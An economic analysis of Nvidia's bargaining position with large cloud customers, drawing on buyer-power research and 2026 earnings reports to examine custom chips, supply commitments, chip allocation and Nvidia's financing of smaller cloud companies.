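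Competition between suppliers offers a different explanation for large-buyer discounts. *A dynamic theory of countervailing power* (Snyder, 1996) assumes several sellers that keep prices high through an unspoken understanding. Any seller could undercut the others to win the current order, but it would lose its share of future profits when they retaliated. A very large order makes undercutting more tempting, so the sellers must charge less for it to preserve their understanding. A buyer can create such an order by saving up its purchases and placing them all at once, and this possibility restrains prices even if the buyer never does it.

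Snyder gives the example of tetracycline, an antibiotic that five American companies sold to the Veterans Administration in the mid-1950s at the same price, $19.1884 a bottle. When the military's purchasing agency placed its first order, for 94,000 bottles, in October 1956, two of the companies kept to the old price and one, Lederle, cut its bid to $11. *Why do larger buyers pay lower prices?* (Snyder, 1998) presents a simpler version of the theory and includes an example with six suppliers, in which three quarters of buyers are small and the rest have greater demand. The small buyers pay the full monopoly price and the large ones pay 24 percent less.

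Snyder's mechanism needs at least two suppliers that could take the order. With only one, there is nobody to undercut, and the discount disappears. The mechanism also fits Nvidia badly because a hyperscaler's own chip competes with Nvidia's mainly for that hyperscaler's business.

### Evidence from the laboratory, television and antibiotics

Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, tested the theory about rising costs with 72 paid volunteers. In each round, three buyers bid for units from one seller. Two wanted one unit each and the third wanted two, and every unit was worth 100 to its buyer. Supplying all four units always cost the seller 80, but the costs of successive units differed between versions of the experiment: 0, 5, 15 and 60 in the first, 20 each in the second, and 60, 15, 5 and 0 in the third.

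In the first version, where costs rise, a small buyer should expect to pay the cost of the most expensive unit, 60. The large buyer wants two units, so the relevant cost is the average of the last two, 37.5. The theory therefore predicts a 37.5 percent discount for the large buyer in this version and none in the second. In the third, several outcomes are consistent with the theory. In the experiment, large buyers did bid less than small ones when costs were rising, but only by 12 percent on average, or 14 percent among accepted bids. In the other two versions, large and small buyers bid almost the same. The results support the idea that rising costs give large buyers an advantage, but a much smaller one than the theory predicts.

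Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, studied the American cable television industry, where companies that produce channels bargain with the operators that carry them. They used several years of advertising revenue data to estimate how a channel's total surplus grows as more operators carry it. If each additional operator adds less surplus than the one before, two operators can strengthen their bargaining position by merging, because together they bargain over more than the last small increment. If each adds more than the one before, merging weakens their position. Chipty and Snyder found the second pattern and concluded that cable operators merged to become more efficient rather than to gain bargaining power.

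But they had no data on the prices operators paid, so their result covers one condition for a discount and doesn't show whether large operators got one. Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016), in *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry*, later estimated that large distributors such as Comcast negotiate fees about 25 percent lower than smaller ones. Both findings can hold only if size helps through something other than the curvature of the channel's surplus, or if the industry changed between the studies. Either way, that curvature is a poor basis for ruling out buyer power in a particular market.

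The closest evidence on a supplier with few rivals comes from medicines. Ellison and Snyder obtained the wholesale prices of 132 antibiotics sold in the United States between January 1992 and August 1996. For the same product, maker and month, they compared what chains (companies with at least four drugstores) paid with what independent drugstores paid. The chains bought more than the independents but had no better alternatives, because neither could sell a different drug to a customer with a prescription for a patented one.

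Ellison and Snyder also compared hospitals with drugstores, because hospitals had better alternatives. A hospital can leave a drug off its formulary, the list of drugs its doctors may prescribe, if the price is too high.

| Type of antibiotic | Chains compared with independents | Hospitals compared with drugstores |
|---|---|---|
| Patented brand | 0.2% more (indistinguishable from zero) | 8% less |
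| Brand after generic versions appear | 0.3% less | 33% less |
| Generic with one maker | 1.7% less | 15% less |
| Generic with several makers | 0.3% less (indistinguishable from zero) | 15% less |

The estimates are differences in the logarithms of prices, which somewhat overstate large discounts, so the 33 percent figure means an ordinary discount of about 28 percent. The data also omit secret rebates, which were rare for drugstores. Hospitals may have received more of them, and if so, their true discounts were larger still.

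The first row is the most relevant to Nvidia. When the supplier was a monopolist, buying in bulk brought no discount, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a discount of even half a percent. When the supplier faced some competition, buying in bulk brought a discount of at most 2 percent. Being able to refuse a product brought a far larger discount. Ellison and Snyder cite a 2008 inquiry by Britain's Competition Commission that found a similar pattern. Large grocers obtained discounts on store-brand goods, where they could switch suppliers, but not on goods sold under the supplier's own brand.

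If this carries over to accelerators, the size of Microsoft's orders gives it little power over Nvidia, and its ability to use something else gives it more. That ability depends on the use, so a hyperscaler may have almost no buyer power over the accelerators it rents out and a good deal over the ones it uses itself. A hyperscaler renting accelerators to customers whose software runs on Nvidia's chips is like the drugstore, because someone else has already chosen the product. But when it runs its own search engine or AI model, it can direct its engineers to use a different chip, much as a hospital directs its doctors.

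The comparison has two limits. Ellison and Snyder's data combine all chains, so they can't show what discount a single buyer with a fifth of a manufacturer's sales would get. More seriously, the theory about *r* may not predict a discount for antibiotics at all. If a manufacturer can make another batch at about the same cost per pill, losing a large customer leaves it no worse off per unit than losing a small one. Normann and colleagues make this point about an earlier version of the study, noting that it does not directly reject the bargaining models. Those models do predict that size will matter when capacity is limited, as it is at the foundry and memory makers Nvidia depends on. The antibiotics results are therefore strong evidence that substitutes matter, but weaker evidence that the size of Nvidia's buyers does it no harm.

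### The advantages of having few customers

Large customers can benefit a supplier even as they push for lower prices. In *Customer-Base Concentration* (2012), Patatoukas measured how concentrated each supplier's customers were in a large sample of supply relationships. Suppliers with more concentrated customers had higher accounting returns in the same period, contrary to the conventional view. Patatoukas attributed this to efficiencies and reported further evidence consistent with concentration causing the higher returns.

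The large customers may still have had buyer power. *Customer-base concentration, profitability and distress across the corporate life cycle* (2014) found that suppliers with a few major customers had lower gross margins, consistent with the bargaining theories, but also had lower inventory costs and turned over their stock faster. A supplier can accept a lower price and still make more profit if its selling costs fall enough. Patatoukas also left out loss-making companies, which are often young. Among young suppliers, a concentrated customer base is associated with lower profits, and the relation becomes positive only for those that survive to a certain age. Nvidia is old and profitable enough to belong to the group for which concentration looks beneficial.

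These efficiencies reduce what a supplier gains from finding other buyers. Suppose the buyers who would pay 26 are small companies, and serving them costs the supplier 8 more per chip in credit checks, support and unsold stock. Its fallback is then worth 18 per chip, so it can get only 24 from the hyperscaler instead of 28. Over 60 chips, the alternative is worth 240 instead of 480, before counting any financial support the supplier has to give those buyers.

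### When a supplier has no reason to seek new buyers

A supplier that can make as many chips as anyone wants at a constant cost can't improve its bargaining position by finding more customers. Its other customers will get their chips whether or not the hyperscaler signs. If the hyperscaler refuses a chip, the supplier doesn't make it, and *r* is the production cost it saves. Signing up ten more neoclouds would bring in more revenue but leave the hyperscaler's price unchanged. The supplier might still look for customers because it wants to grow or fears losing a large account.

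The supplier's motive to find new buyers is also weak at the other extreme, when chips are so scarce that other customers would take the hyperscaler's entire order for close to what the hyperscaler would pay. The supplier can already sell those chips elsewhere, so more buyers would not improve its terms. New buyers help mainly between these extremes, when supply is limited but existing customers would take a large refused order only at a discount. Because new buyers take time to build up, the supplier's motive depends on the market it expects when they are ready.

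The price also depends on how the two sides bargain. Equal division is a convenient assumption, but a supplier with no close rival may be able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It would then charge the hyperscaler's maximum, *v* − *b*, which is 30 in the original example. Other buyers at 26 would not raise that price. They would matter only if the hyperscaler's alternative improved so much that it would no longer pay 26. On this view, the closer Nvidia comes to a true monopoly, the less it gains today from using other customers as leverage.

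Even a supplier that wants a stronger position has other ways to get one. In the formula, making a chip worth 16 more to the hyperscaler raises the price by 8, as much as raising the outside offer from 10 to 26. Inderst and Wey argue that large buyers can therefore push a supplier to invest in lower costs and better quality. Their model depends on competition among the buyers. When the supplier improves its product, a buyer that has walked away faces rivals using the improved version, so its alternative is worth less. Nvidia's rapid release of better chips could therefore be as much a response to buyer power as its dealings with neoclouds are. By the same reasoning, those dealings have a second use, because a hyperscaler that gave up Nvidia's chips would have to compete for cloud customers against neoclouds that still had them.

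New buyers also help the supplier less if their own demand comes from the hyperscalers. Suppose 30 of the 60 chips that others would take at 26 are for neoclouds planning to rent them to the same hyperscaler. If a dispute leads the hyperscaler to cancel those rentals too, the supplier may get only 10 for each of the 30. Its average fallback then drops from 26 to 18, and the price from 28 to 24. If the hyperscaler keeps renting, the neoclouds improve the hyperscaler's fallback, because it can still use the Nvidia chips it declined to buy. CoreWeave relies heavily on Microsoft, so it would protect Nvidia from Microsoft less than a neocloud of the same size with its own customers would.

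## Why Nvidia seeks more buyers while chips are scarce

In August 2026, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. This was its first forecast for a full year ahead, according to Gerut (2026) in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*. Customers' plans pointed to growth of 100 percent, but Nvidia did not expect to have enough chips. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress told investors that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028. Martin (2026) put the shortfall at roughly $100 billion in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*.

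If a seller can already sell any chip that one customer turns down to another at about the same price, it seems to have no reason to look for more buyers. Nvidia's sales to neoclouds and governments would then show only that these buyers wanted chips too.

However, the shortage is not very large compared with what Nvidia's biggest customers buy. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports a forecast of nearly $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, which would bring fiscal 2027 revenue to about $424 billion. Growth of 70 percent would raise revenue to about $720 billion in fiscal 2028, including some $670 billion from data centers. If Microsoft kept the 21 percent share that Epoch AI estimated for 2025, its purchases would be about $140 billion. The unmet demand, 30 percent of fiscal 2027 revenue, would be about $127 billion.

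Unmet demand could therefore almost replace Microsoft's orders, but only if it all came from other companies. Some of it must come from the hyperscalers, probably including Microsoft itself. Microsoft is unlikely to stop buying all at once, but if three or four hyperscalers each halved their orders, Nvidia would lose about as much business as it would by losing Microsoft, and unmet demand would shrink too.

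### Customers with chips of their own

The hyperscalers' own chips are at very different stages. The figures below come from *Nvidia and the Hyperscalers High Stakes Poker Game* (UncoverAlpha, 2026). UncoverAlpha is an investor newsletter that draws on company statements and press reports, so the figures are secondhand.

| Company | Chip | Volume so far | Plans | Outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
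| Google | TPU | More than 3 million a year | About 3.5 gigawatts more for Anthropic from 2027 | Rents out TPUs and now sells complete systems |
| Amazon | Trainium | More than 500,000 in one cluster for Anthropic | 1 million in the same cluster | Rents them out |
| Microsoft | Maia | Tens of thousands of the current model | More than 300,000 in 2027, and eventually over 1 million | Hopes to attract Anthropic |
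| OpenAI | Custom chips with Broadcom | No figure | 10 gigawatts | None known |

The counts in the table are only a rough guide, because one chip may do much more work than another. Google is clearly the furthest ahead, and it now competes with Nvidia for other companies' orders. Microsoft, Nvidia's largest customer, has made the least progress. Its planned 300,000 Maia chips would be a small number compared with its purchases from Nvidia, since Amazon plans to install about a million Nvidia GPUs a year and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon buys less than half as much from Nvidia as Microsoft does. Microsoft could therefore put only limited pressure on Nvidia in 2027, but more later if Maia meets its reported target of costing 30 to 40 percent less than Nvidia's chips.

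Custom chips are best suited to inference, which means running a finished AI model. The work is predictable, so a chip designed for it can do it more cheaply than a general-purpose GPU. Training a new model is harder to move to custom chips, because thousands of chips must work closely together and Nvidia's networking and software are strongest there. UncoverAlpha expects most future demand to come from inference. It also cites Amazon's Graviton, a general-purpose processor that now handles most of the ordinary computing in Amazon's cloud, as an example of what a hyperscaler can do once its own chip design matures.

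Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, disagrees that these chips are close substitutes for Nvidia's. He told investors in August that many of the chips handle only inference, for a single cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's for every stage of AI work in any cloud. He expects AI developers to need Nvidia as they expand into data centers they have not built themselves.

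Anthropic is a difficult case for this argument. According to UncoverAlpha, it has built most of its work around Google's and Amazon's chips and wants as many options as possible to bring prices down. Nvidia is protected in the rental market because customers rent the chips their software runs on, but that protection is much weaker if the largest renters can use several types. OpenAI is also moving in this direction. An analyst on the August call pointed out that Nvidia was investing in OpenAI just as OpenAI was promoting its own chip, Jalapeño, as better than Blackwell, the generation Nvidia was then selling.

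Customers outside the hyperscalers are much less likely to design their own chips. Kress said they had "no interest in designing their own custom silicon", and Huang said they needed Nvidia to supply an entire working system. These remarks suit the idea that Nvidia wants buyers who cannot replace it, but they suit a simple wish for growth equally well, since Huang also said that this half of the business was doubling every year and might eventually become the larger half.

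New buyers take years to develop, which is better evidence that Nvidia might look for more customers during a shortage. Huang said that a customer now often has to secure land, power and a building two or three years before it can install anything. A neocloud that starts in 2026 might therefore be ready for large shipments only in 2028 or 2029, when more of the hyperscalers' own chips should be available. Nvidia would probably be too late if it waited for the shortage to end before developing alternatives to the hyperscalers.

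Amazon's latest order is the best evidence that the hyperscalers are not leaving soon. Kress announced in August that Amazon would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between that quarter and July 2028. She also said that a site of 4.25 gigawatts could hold about 1.5 million GPUs and that each gigawatt of the coming generation, Vera Rubin, was worth about $40 billion to Nvidia. By those figures the order would be worth

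2 million × (4.25 × $40 billion / 1.5 million) ≈ $227 billion,

or about $28 billion a quarter. This is probably too high, because some of the GPUs may belong to the cheaper Blackwell generation and Amazon may not buy all its networking equipment from Nvidia. But even half as much would be about 8 percent of Nvidia's expected data center sales in fiscal 2028, close to the 9 percent that Epoch AI estimated for Amazon in 2025.

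Amazon's chip business, which includes Trainium and Graviton, already brings in more than $25 billion a year. Amazon can thus expand its own chips quickly and still need as many of Nvidia's, as long as its total demand keeps growing. The order makes it unlikely that Amazon will suddenly stop buying from Nvidia before mid-2028, but it does not show that Amazon lacks buyer power, which in the bargaining formula can lower the price without reducing sales.

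### Supplies ordered years ahead

Nvidia also has reason to worry about losing customers because it has to reserve memory and manufacturing capacity long before it sells the finished chips. Its commitments to buy supplies were $119 billion in the quarter to April 2026 and $279 billion in the next quarter. By October they had reached $390 billion, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. They more than tripled in six months, while quarterly revenue grew by about 42 percent.

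The products Nvidia sold in the quarter to October cost it about $29 billion to produce. At that rate, its $390 billion of commitments would cover more than three years of production. But Nvidia expects to grow quickly. If its annual revenue were $720 billion, at the gross margin of 72 to 73 percent that Kress forecast for fiscal 2028, a year's production would cost about $200 billion and the commitments would cover about two years. Nvidia would need to sell roughly $1.4 trillion worth of products to use them up. These figures are rough because the commitments pay for capacity as well as parts, and prices will change.

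Such commitments raise the cost of losing an order. Suppose a system sells for $100 and its parts cost $25, a margin close to Nvidia's recent gross margin of 75 percent. If a buyer pulls out before Nvidia has ordered the parts, Nvidia can cancel production and loses $75 of profit. If it has already promised to buy the parts, it must still pay for them, and unless it finds another customer, it is $100 worse off than if the sale had gone through.

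Before committing to buy the parts, Nvidia would rather cancel production than sell the system for less than $25. Afterward it would take almost any price, because it has to pay for the parts whether or not it sells the system. If it then can't agree on a price with a hyperscaler, its alternative is whatever other buyers will offer. Nvidia may be able to use some of the parts in other products, but it releases new generations so quickly that it has limited time to do so.

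The hyperscalers commit much later. UncoverAlpha reports that in mid-2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors they would secure land, buildings and power years ahead but buy chips only months before a data center opened. Microsoft's Amy Hood said that if demand weakens, "you just slow down" the chip purchases, which are the largest expense. This leaves Nvidia with most of the risk, because it orders parts for 2028 on the assumption that customers will want the chips, while they can wait until 2028 to decide.

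Amazon's two-year order is an exception, and Nvidia seems to be encouraging others like it. Kress said in August that certain customers with strong credit ratings had received more time to pay for large purchases shipped over several quarters. Nvidia's receivables, the money its customers owe it, rose from $38 billion in January to $63 billion in July. It is unusual for a seller that cannot meet demand to offer longer credit. Nvidia may be doing so to get large buyers to commit earlier, and the offer suggests that they have some bargaining power even during a shortage.

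### The reported surplus

*'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Huang told his finance staff that big cloud companies planned to use other chips. This left Nvidia committed to buying more memory and wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make chips, than it needed. Huang asked the staff for a way to judge whether Nvidia's guarantees for smaller companies were worth the cost.

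*Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes another Journal report, which connects the surplus to the search for customers. According to that report, Nvidia's hardware prices had driven even major cloud companies to look elsewhere, and Nvidia faced an "avalanche" of wafers and memory. Huang responded with more financing deals for smaller cloud companies, hoping to gain loyal customers who would use up the stock.

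If this is accurate, it is the strongest evidence available that Nvidia builds up other buyers because it fears losing the hyperscalers. It gives both a cause and a response, whereas Nvidia has publicly mentioned only opportunity. But both accounts come secondhand through another publication, and they do not fully agree. In one, Huang made more deals because of the surplus, while in the other he questioned the deals at about the time he described the surplus. He may have made more deals first and questioned them later, since Nvidia announced its financing program in July and had paused some deals by the end of August.

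Tangermann also repeats speculation that Nvidia created an artificial shortage to keep prices high. The accounts offer little support for this, because Nvidia tripled its orders for parts, which it would have no reason to do if it wanted to restrict supply.

Nvidia's public statements from the same months are hard to reconcile with a surplus. Kress gave her forecast of a long shortage on August 26 and described memory as extremely scarce and expensive. In October, Huang ruled out an oversupply of memory chips before 2029, according to IT-Times' *Nvidia-CEO Jensen Huang gibt Entwarnung* (2026).

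Both accounts could be right about different periods. Nvidia might be short of parts for 2027 and still have ordered too many for later years. A company can also have spare wafers but lack another component it needs to finish a system, such as networking equipment. A mismatch between components explains less about memory, since the Journal reported a surplus of it and Kress a shortage. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in talking about shortage, because such talk encourages customers to order earlier and suppliers to add capacity. Huang said he gave the forecast so that customers, shareholders and suppliers would see the same picture. The Journal's sources may have had their own reasons to talk about a surplus, particularly if they had lost an argument over financing.

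The financial results up to October support the public version, at least for the near term. Nvidia had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter and took in $115.8 billion, with a gross margin of almost 75 percent. A company with too many chips would probably have had to cut its prices. Inventory had risen from $21 billion in January to $32 billion in July, but Kress attributed the rise to the launch of Vera Rubin, and the July total equaled only about four months of production costs. Neither figure rules out a future surplus, because supplies that Nvidia has committed to buy do not count as inventory until they arrive.

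Evidence of weaker demand appeared in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 percent within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，"大空头"伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The summary attributes this to a new American export order that left extra chips in the United States, higher borrowing costs, and delays in building data centers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers also saw signs that some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed.

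The decline was uneven. SpaceX, which rents out some of its accelerators, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. A single government order can also lower rents for a few weeks. But the shortage that Kress expected to last until 2028 was already easing in part of the market three months after she described it. A supplier with $390 billion of parts on order would have had good reason to prepare for the shortage to ease.

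Nvidia has also tried to reserve future demand for its own chips. It guaranteed some of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a large Ohio site owned by the developer SB Energy, in return for a promise that the site would host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. The Information has since reported that OpenAI is in talks to install its Jalapeño chips at an SB Energy data center. If that is the Ohio site, OpenAI would need one of the exceptions or a change in the agreement.

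### Who gets the chips

A shortage may even make it cheaper for Nvidia to build up rivals to the hyperscalers. When customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it has to choose who gets them. It can sell a neocloud ten thousand accelerators that Microsoft also wanted without losing revenue, because it would sell them all anyway. Once chips are plentiful, Microsoft can buy as many as it wants, and Nvidia has to spend money to help the neocloud grow faster.

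The choice has a drawback, because a hyperscaler that cannot get enough of Nvidia's chips has more reason to develop its own. Nvidia could largely avoid choosing among customers by raising prices until demand matched supply. Kress announced price increases for early fiscal 2028 but still expected demand to exceed supply that year, so some customers would have to wait even at the higher prices.

Little is publicly known about how Nvidia allocates its chips. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Huang has always closely watched how the company divides them among its cloud customers. A machine-written French summary of that article, Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), adds that he needs to keep some clouds loyal to Nvidia rather than to Google's TPUs or AMD's chips. That aim is sensible,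 but the summary gives no example of a hyperscaler that received fewer chips so that a neocloud could have more.

Huang seems to regard the decision as his to make. In October, he told the heads of several neoclouds that they should get their customers to pay in advance. According to people who heard him, he added that he didn't need the neoclouds and "could just give all this capacity to Elon". Huang left his post on November 12 and returned eleven days later, as Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports, so he is again in charge of these choices.

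The remark also shows that Nvidia's alternative to the hyperscalers need not be many small companies. SpaceX is not one of the usual five hyperscalers and, according to UncoverAlpha, has spoken of using only Nvidia's chips. One very large, loyal buyer could give Nvidia much of the protection that twenty neoclouds would, while adding only one company for an overseer to deal with.

Nvidia may also favor neoclouds because they pay more per chip. A former employee of Nebius, quoted by UncoverAlpha, said that neoclouds get far smaller discounts than companies that buy in bulk, and Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less per chip. If so, the case that Nvidia has a strategic motive is weaker, because a company interested only in this quarter's profit would also favor neoclouds. However, the higher price may only make up for the extra cost and risk of dealing with a smaller buyer.

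The same former employee said that Nvidia would prefer neoclouds to serve many smaller customers rather than sign large contracts with hyperscalers. If Nvidia cared only about how many chips it sold, it would have less reason to mind who rented them. It might want neoclouds to have steadier business, especially where it has guaranteed part of their income. It might also want buyers whose demand does not depend on the hyperscalers. Neoclouds' demand still partly does, since Kress listed hyperscalers' own rentals among the reasons neoclouds were buying more.

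Nvidia shows no consistent favoritism among customers when it releases new products. Nebius was to be the first company to receive a new Nvidia system for fast inference. Oracle, SpaceX and Amazon were the lead customers for its new Vera processor, and every major hyperscaler had ordered Vera Rubin by August.

The results for the quarter to October are the clearest evidence against the idea that Nvidia reserves chips for smaller buyers. Kress had predicted that ACIE would provide most of that quarter's growth and that hyperscale growth would pick up later. Instead, hyperscale revenue rose by $11.4 billion, or 23 percent, and ACIE revenue rose by $7.2 billion, or 18 percent.

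ACIE may not have fallen short of her expectations. Her forecast implied that total revenue would rise by about $12 billion, so an ACIE increase of $7.2 billion would have been more than half of that rise. But Nvidia sold almost $8 billion more than it had forecast, and the hyperscalers seem to have received most of the extra. Nvidia could have used the unexpected supply to build up other buyers if that had been its main concern.

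The smaller buyers may have been unable to take more chips. A neocloud needs a finished building and a lender before it can accept a shipment, and Nvidia had begun to limit its financial support in August. Hyperscalers have more sites and can pay from their own income. A shortage lets Nvidia choose its customers, but only among those ready to install the chips.

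## How Nvidia finances smaller cloud companies

A neocloud has to spend heavily before its first customer pays. In August 2026, Huang put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center at about $60 billion, according to FactSet's transcript *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). At that rate, even a 100-megawatt site costs $6 billion, more than CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. The hyperscalers face similar prices, but they can cover much of the bill with profits from advertising, online shopping or office software. Lenders charge them low interest on the rest because those profits would probably continue even if AI disappointed.

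### Why neoclouds borrow on worse terms

A neocloud can offer lenders its chips and rental contracts as security, but neither is ideal. The chips lose value whenever Nvidia releases a better generation, and the value of a contract depends on the customer's ability to pay. Kress said that lenders typically want one customer to commit to a site's whole capacity for a long period. Few companies other than the hyperscalers have good enough credit for lenders to rely on such a commitment.

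A neocloud that leases its entire site to Microsoft will get its loan, but it does little to reduce Nvidia's dependence on Microsoft. One with fifty small customers would reduce that dependence more, but it would find it much harder to borrow.

Borrowing became more expensive in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15 percent and that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, another neocloud, fell by 15 to 20 percent in a week. Neoclouds were taking short-term loans against their hardware, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Nebius, for instance, took a 364-day loan from Citi while the market for riskier corporate bonds was on hold until after the midterm elections. A company that pays for chips this way has to find new lenders long before it has earned back what the chips cost.

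Nvidia can borrow far more cheaply than neoclouds can. In June 2026 it sold $25 billion of bonds, and the ten-year ones cost it about 5 percent a year. Interest on $6 billion would be $300 million a year at that rate and $900 million at 15 percent. Few neoclouds would pay 15 percent on all their debt, since loans secured on chips usually cost less than bonds. But the gap is wide enough that a neocloud and its lenders benefit a lot if Nvidia promises to pay when the neocloud cannot.

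Nvidia offers longer payment terms, of up to a year, to customers with investment-grade credit ratings, who need them least. It uses other financial instruments for neoclouds.

| Instrument | Size in July 2026 | Who puts up the money | When Nvidia loses | What Nvidia gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in neoclouds | Over $7bn, including promised investments | Nvidia | The shares fall | A share of any gain, and a customer better able to borrow |
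| Lease guarantees | $3.5bn at most | The neocloud, which pays its own rent | The neocloud defaults on the rent | A building for its chips |
| Leases Nvidia plans to hand on | $20bn | Nvidia, until someone takes over the lease | Nobody takes it over | Space ready for a customer |
| Take-or-pay commitments | $36bn | Lenders and the neocloud | Rents fall or capacity stands empty | A chip sale and sometimes part of the rental revenue |
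| Outside capital platforms | Over $500bn planned | Investment firms and their clients | Depends on the final agreements | Sales to customers with weak credit |

### Shares and leases

Lenders seldom finance the whole cost of a project, and Nvidia helps fill the gap by buying shares in the neocloud. Suppose a site costs 100 and lenders provide 80. Nvidia buys new shares for 10, and other investors supply the last 10. If two-thirds of the cost is spent on Nvidia's products, roughly the proportion for its new Vera Rubin generation, Nvidia takes in 67 and earns about 50 in gross profit. If the neocloud fails, shareholders bear the first losses, so Nvidia might lose its 10 but would keep the 50 it earned on the sale.

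Neoclouds account for only a small part of Nvidia's investments. Tunguz (2026) values its share portfolio at $101 billion, and nearly $50 billion of Nvidia's investment has gone into the leading AI developers. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025, and recorded $23.7 billion of gains. Many of those gains are unrealized, since Nvidia cannot yet sell $36.9 billion of its shares in public companies. A slump that hurt Nvidia's chip sales could also shrink these gains.

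A lease guarantee helps at an earlier stage, when a neocloud is looking for a building. The owner may not want a young company as a tenant for five or seven years, so Nvidia promises to pay the rent if the neocloud defaults. Nvidia's maximum exposure falls as the neocloud pays its rent, and the neoclouds have set aside $712 million in escrow, about a fifth of the total exposure. These guarantees hardly changed in the first half of 2026, so they cannot explain much of the rise in Nvidia's sales to customers other than the hyperscalers that year.

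Nvidia has also signed some leases itself. They run for about fifteen years from fiscal 2028 or 2029, and Nvidia expects to pass them to other companies. Signing a lease is riskier than giving a guarantee, because Nvidia owes the rent from the start if no one takes over the lease.

### A promise to rent

In a take-or-pay commitment, Nvidia promises to pay for a set amount of a neocloud's capacity whether or not anyone uses it. These commitments total $36 billion. They start at $6 billion in fiscal 2028 and stay between $6 billion and $8 billion a year through fiscal 2031, with $9 billion left for later years. Nvidia has separately agreed to rent $29 billion of cloud capacity for its own research.

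The neocloud may withdraw the capacity from Nvidia whenever another customer will pay more. Nvidia's obligation shrinks as outside customers take the capacity, and if the site meets certain conditions, Nvidia receives a share of what those customers pay. In financial terms, Nvidia has given the neocloud an option to sell computing time to Nvidia at a fixed price.

For example, a site might have 100 units of capacity and debt payments of 60 a year, with Nvidia guaranteeing 40 of the units at a price of 1 per unit per year. If market rents fall to 0.3, the site earns 40 from Nvidia and 60 × 0.3 = 18 from other customers. The total is 58, which is 2 less than its debt payments. Nvidia pays 40 for capacity that it could rent out for only 12, so it loses 28.

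If rents instead rise to 1.5 per unit, the neocloud takes back the 40 units and rents all 100 to outside customers for 150. If Nvidia's share is 10 percent of outside rent above 40, Nvidia receives 11 without having paid for any capacity, and the neocloud keeps 139.

| Market rent per unit | Site's income without Nvidia | Site's income with Nvidia | Left after debt payments | Nvidia's gain or loss |
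|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 58 | −2 | −28 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 76 | 16 | −16 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 139 | 79 | 11 |

The guarantee lowers the minimum rent at which the site can pay its debts from 0.6 to about 0.33. The lender therefore gets most of the protection that a long contract with a hyperscaler would give, while the neocloud can still serve many small customers. Kress presented this freedom as the reason for the scheme. That reason fits the strategic explanation well, because a company that cared only about selling chips would be just as happy if Microsoft rented the whole site.

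Nvidia also earns money on the chips. If the site bought 200 worth of them, Nvidia would make a gross profit of 150 at its recent margin. If rents then stayed at 0.3 for five years, the guarantee would cost Nvidia 5 × 28 = 140, leaving it with a gain of 10. Kress described Nvidia as being "paid twice", first for the hardware and then from the rent.

But the first payment is a benefit of the guarantee only if Nvidia would not have sold the chips without it. In a shortage, Nvidia could have sold them to another buyer, often a hyperscaler, without a guarantee. In that case the 150 does not count as a benefit, and Nvidia has risked losing 140 in return for a small share of the rent and a customer it might not otherwise have had. A company that wanted only to maximize this year's sales would be unlikely to accept those terms. Nvidia might accept them if it expected the shortage to end, whether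 because hyperscalers would switch to their own chips or because it had ordered parts for several years ahead and needed buyers for the output.

The example also covers only one site. Rents for the same kind of chip tend to fall at all sites together, so Nvidia would have to pay on many guarantees at once, probably just as its own sales weakened. Nvidia replies that its chips can move to other customers. That helps when a single neocloud fails, but much less when all of them have empty capacity.

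### Other people's money

Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up financing platforms that would raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. This is the largest figure in Nvidia's plans and the least firm, because it is a target "over time" and the companies still had to reach definitive agreements. Nvidia has put $3.3 billion into firms that finance infrastructure. It could lose up to $4.7 billion on some of those holdings, including money it has promised but not yet paid.

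The platforms would help neoclouds less than the size of the figure suggests. Kress described them as a way for the leading AI developers to build data centers, because those companies were growing faster than their credit allowed. If the platforms buy chips and lease them to OpenAI, for example, an investment fund will own the chips on paper, but OpenAI will still decide what runs on them.

A similar caution applies to the best-known estimate of Nvidia's support. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the company as "something of a central bank" for firms that widen its market beyond the technology giants. Parekh breaks the estimate down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and over $7 billion of shares. The first number equals the sum of four items in Nvidia's filing for July:

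$36 billion + $20 billion + $3.5 billion + $105 billion = $164.5 billion.

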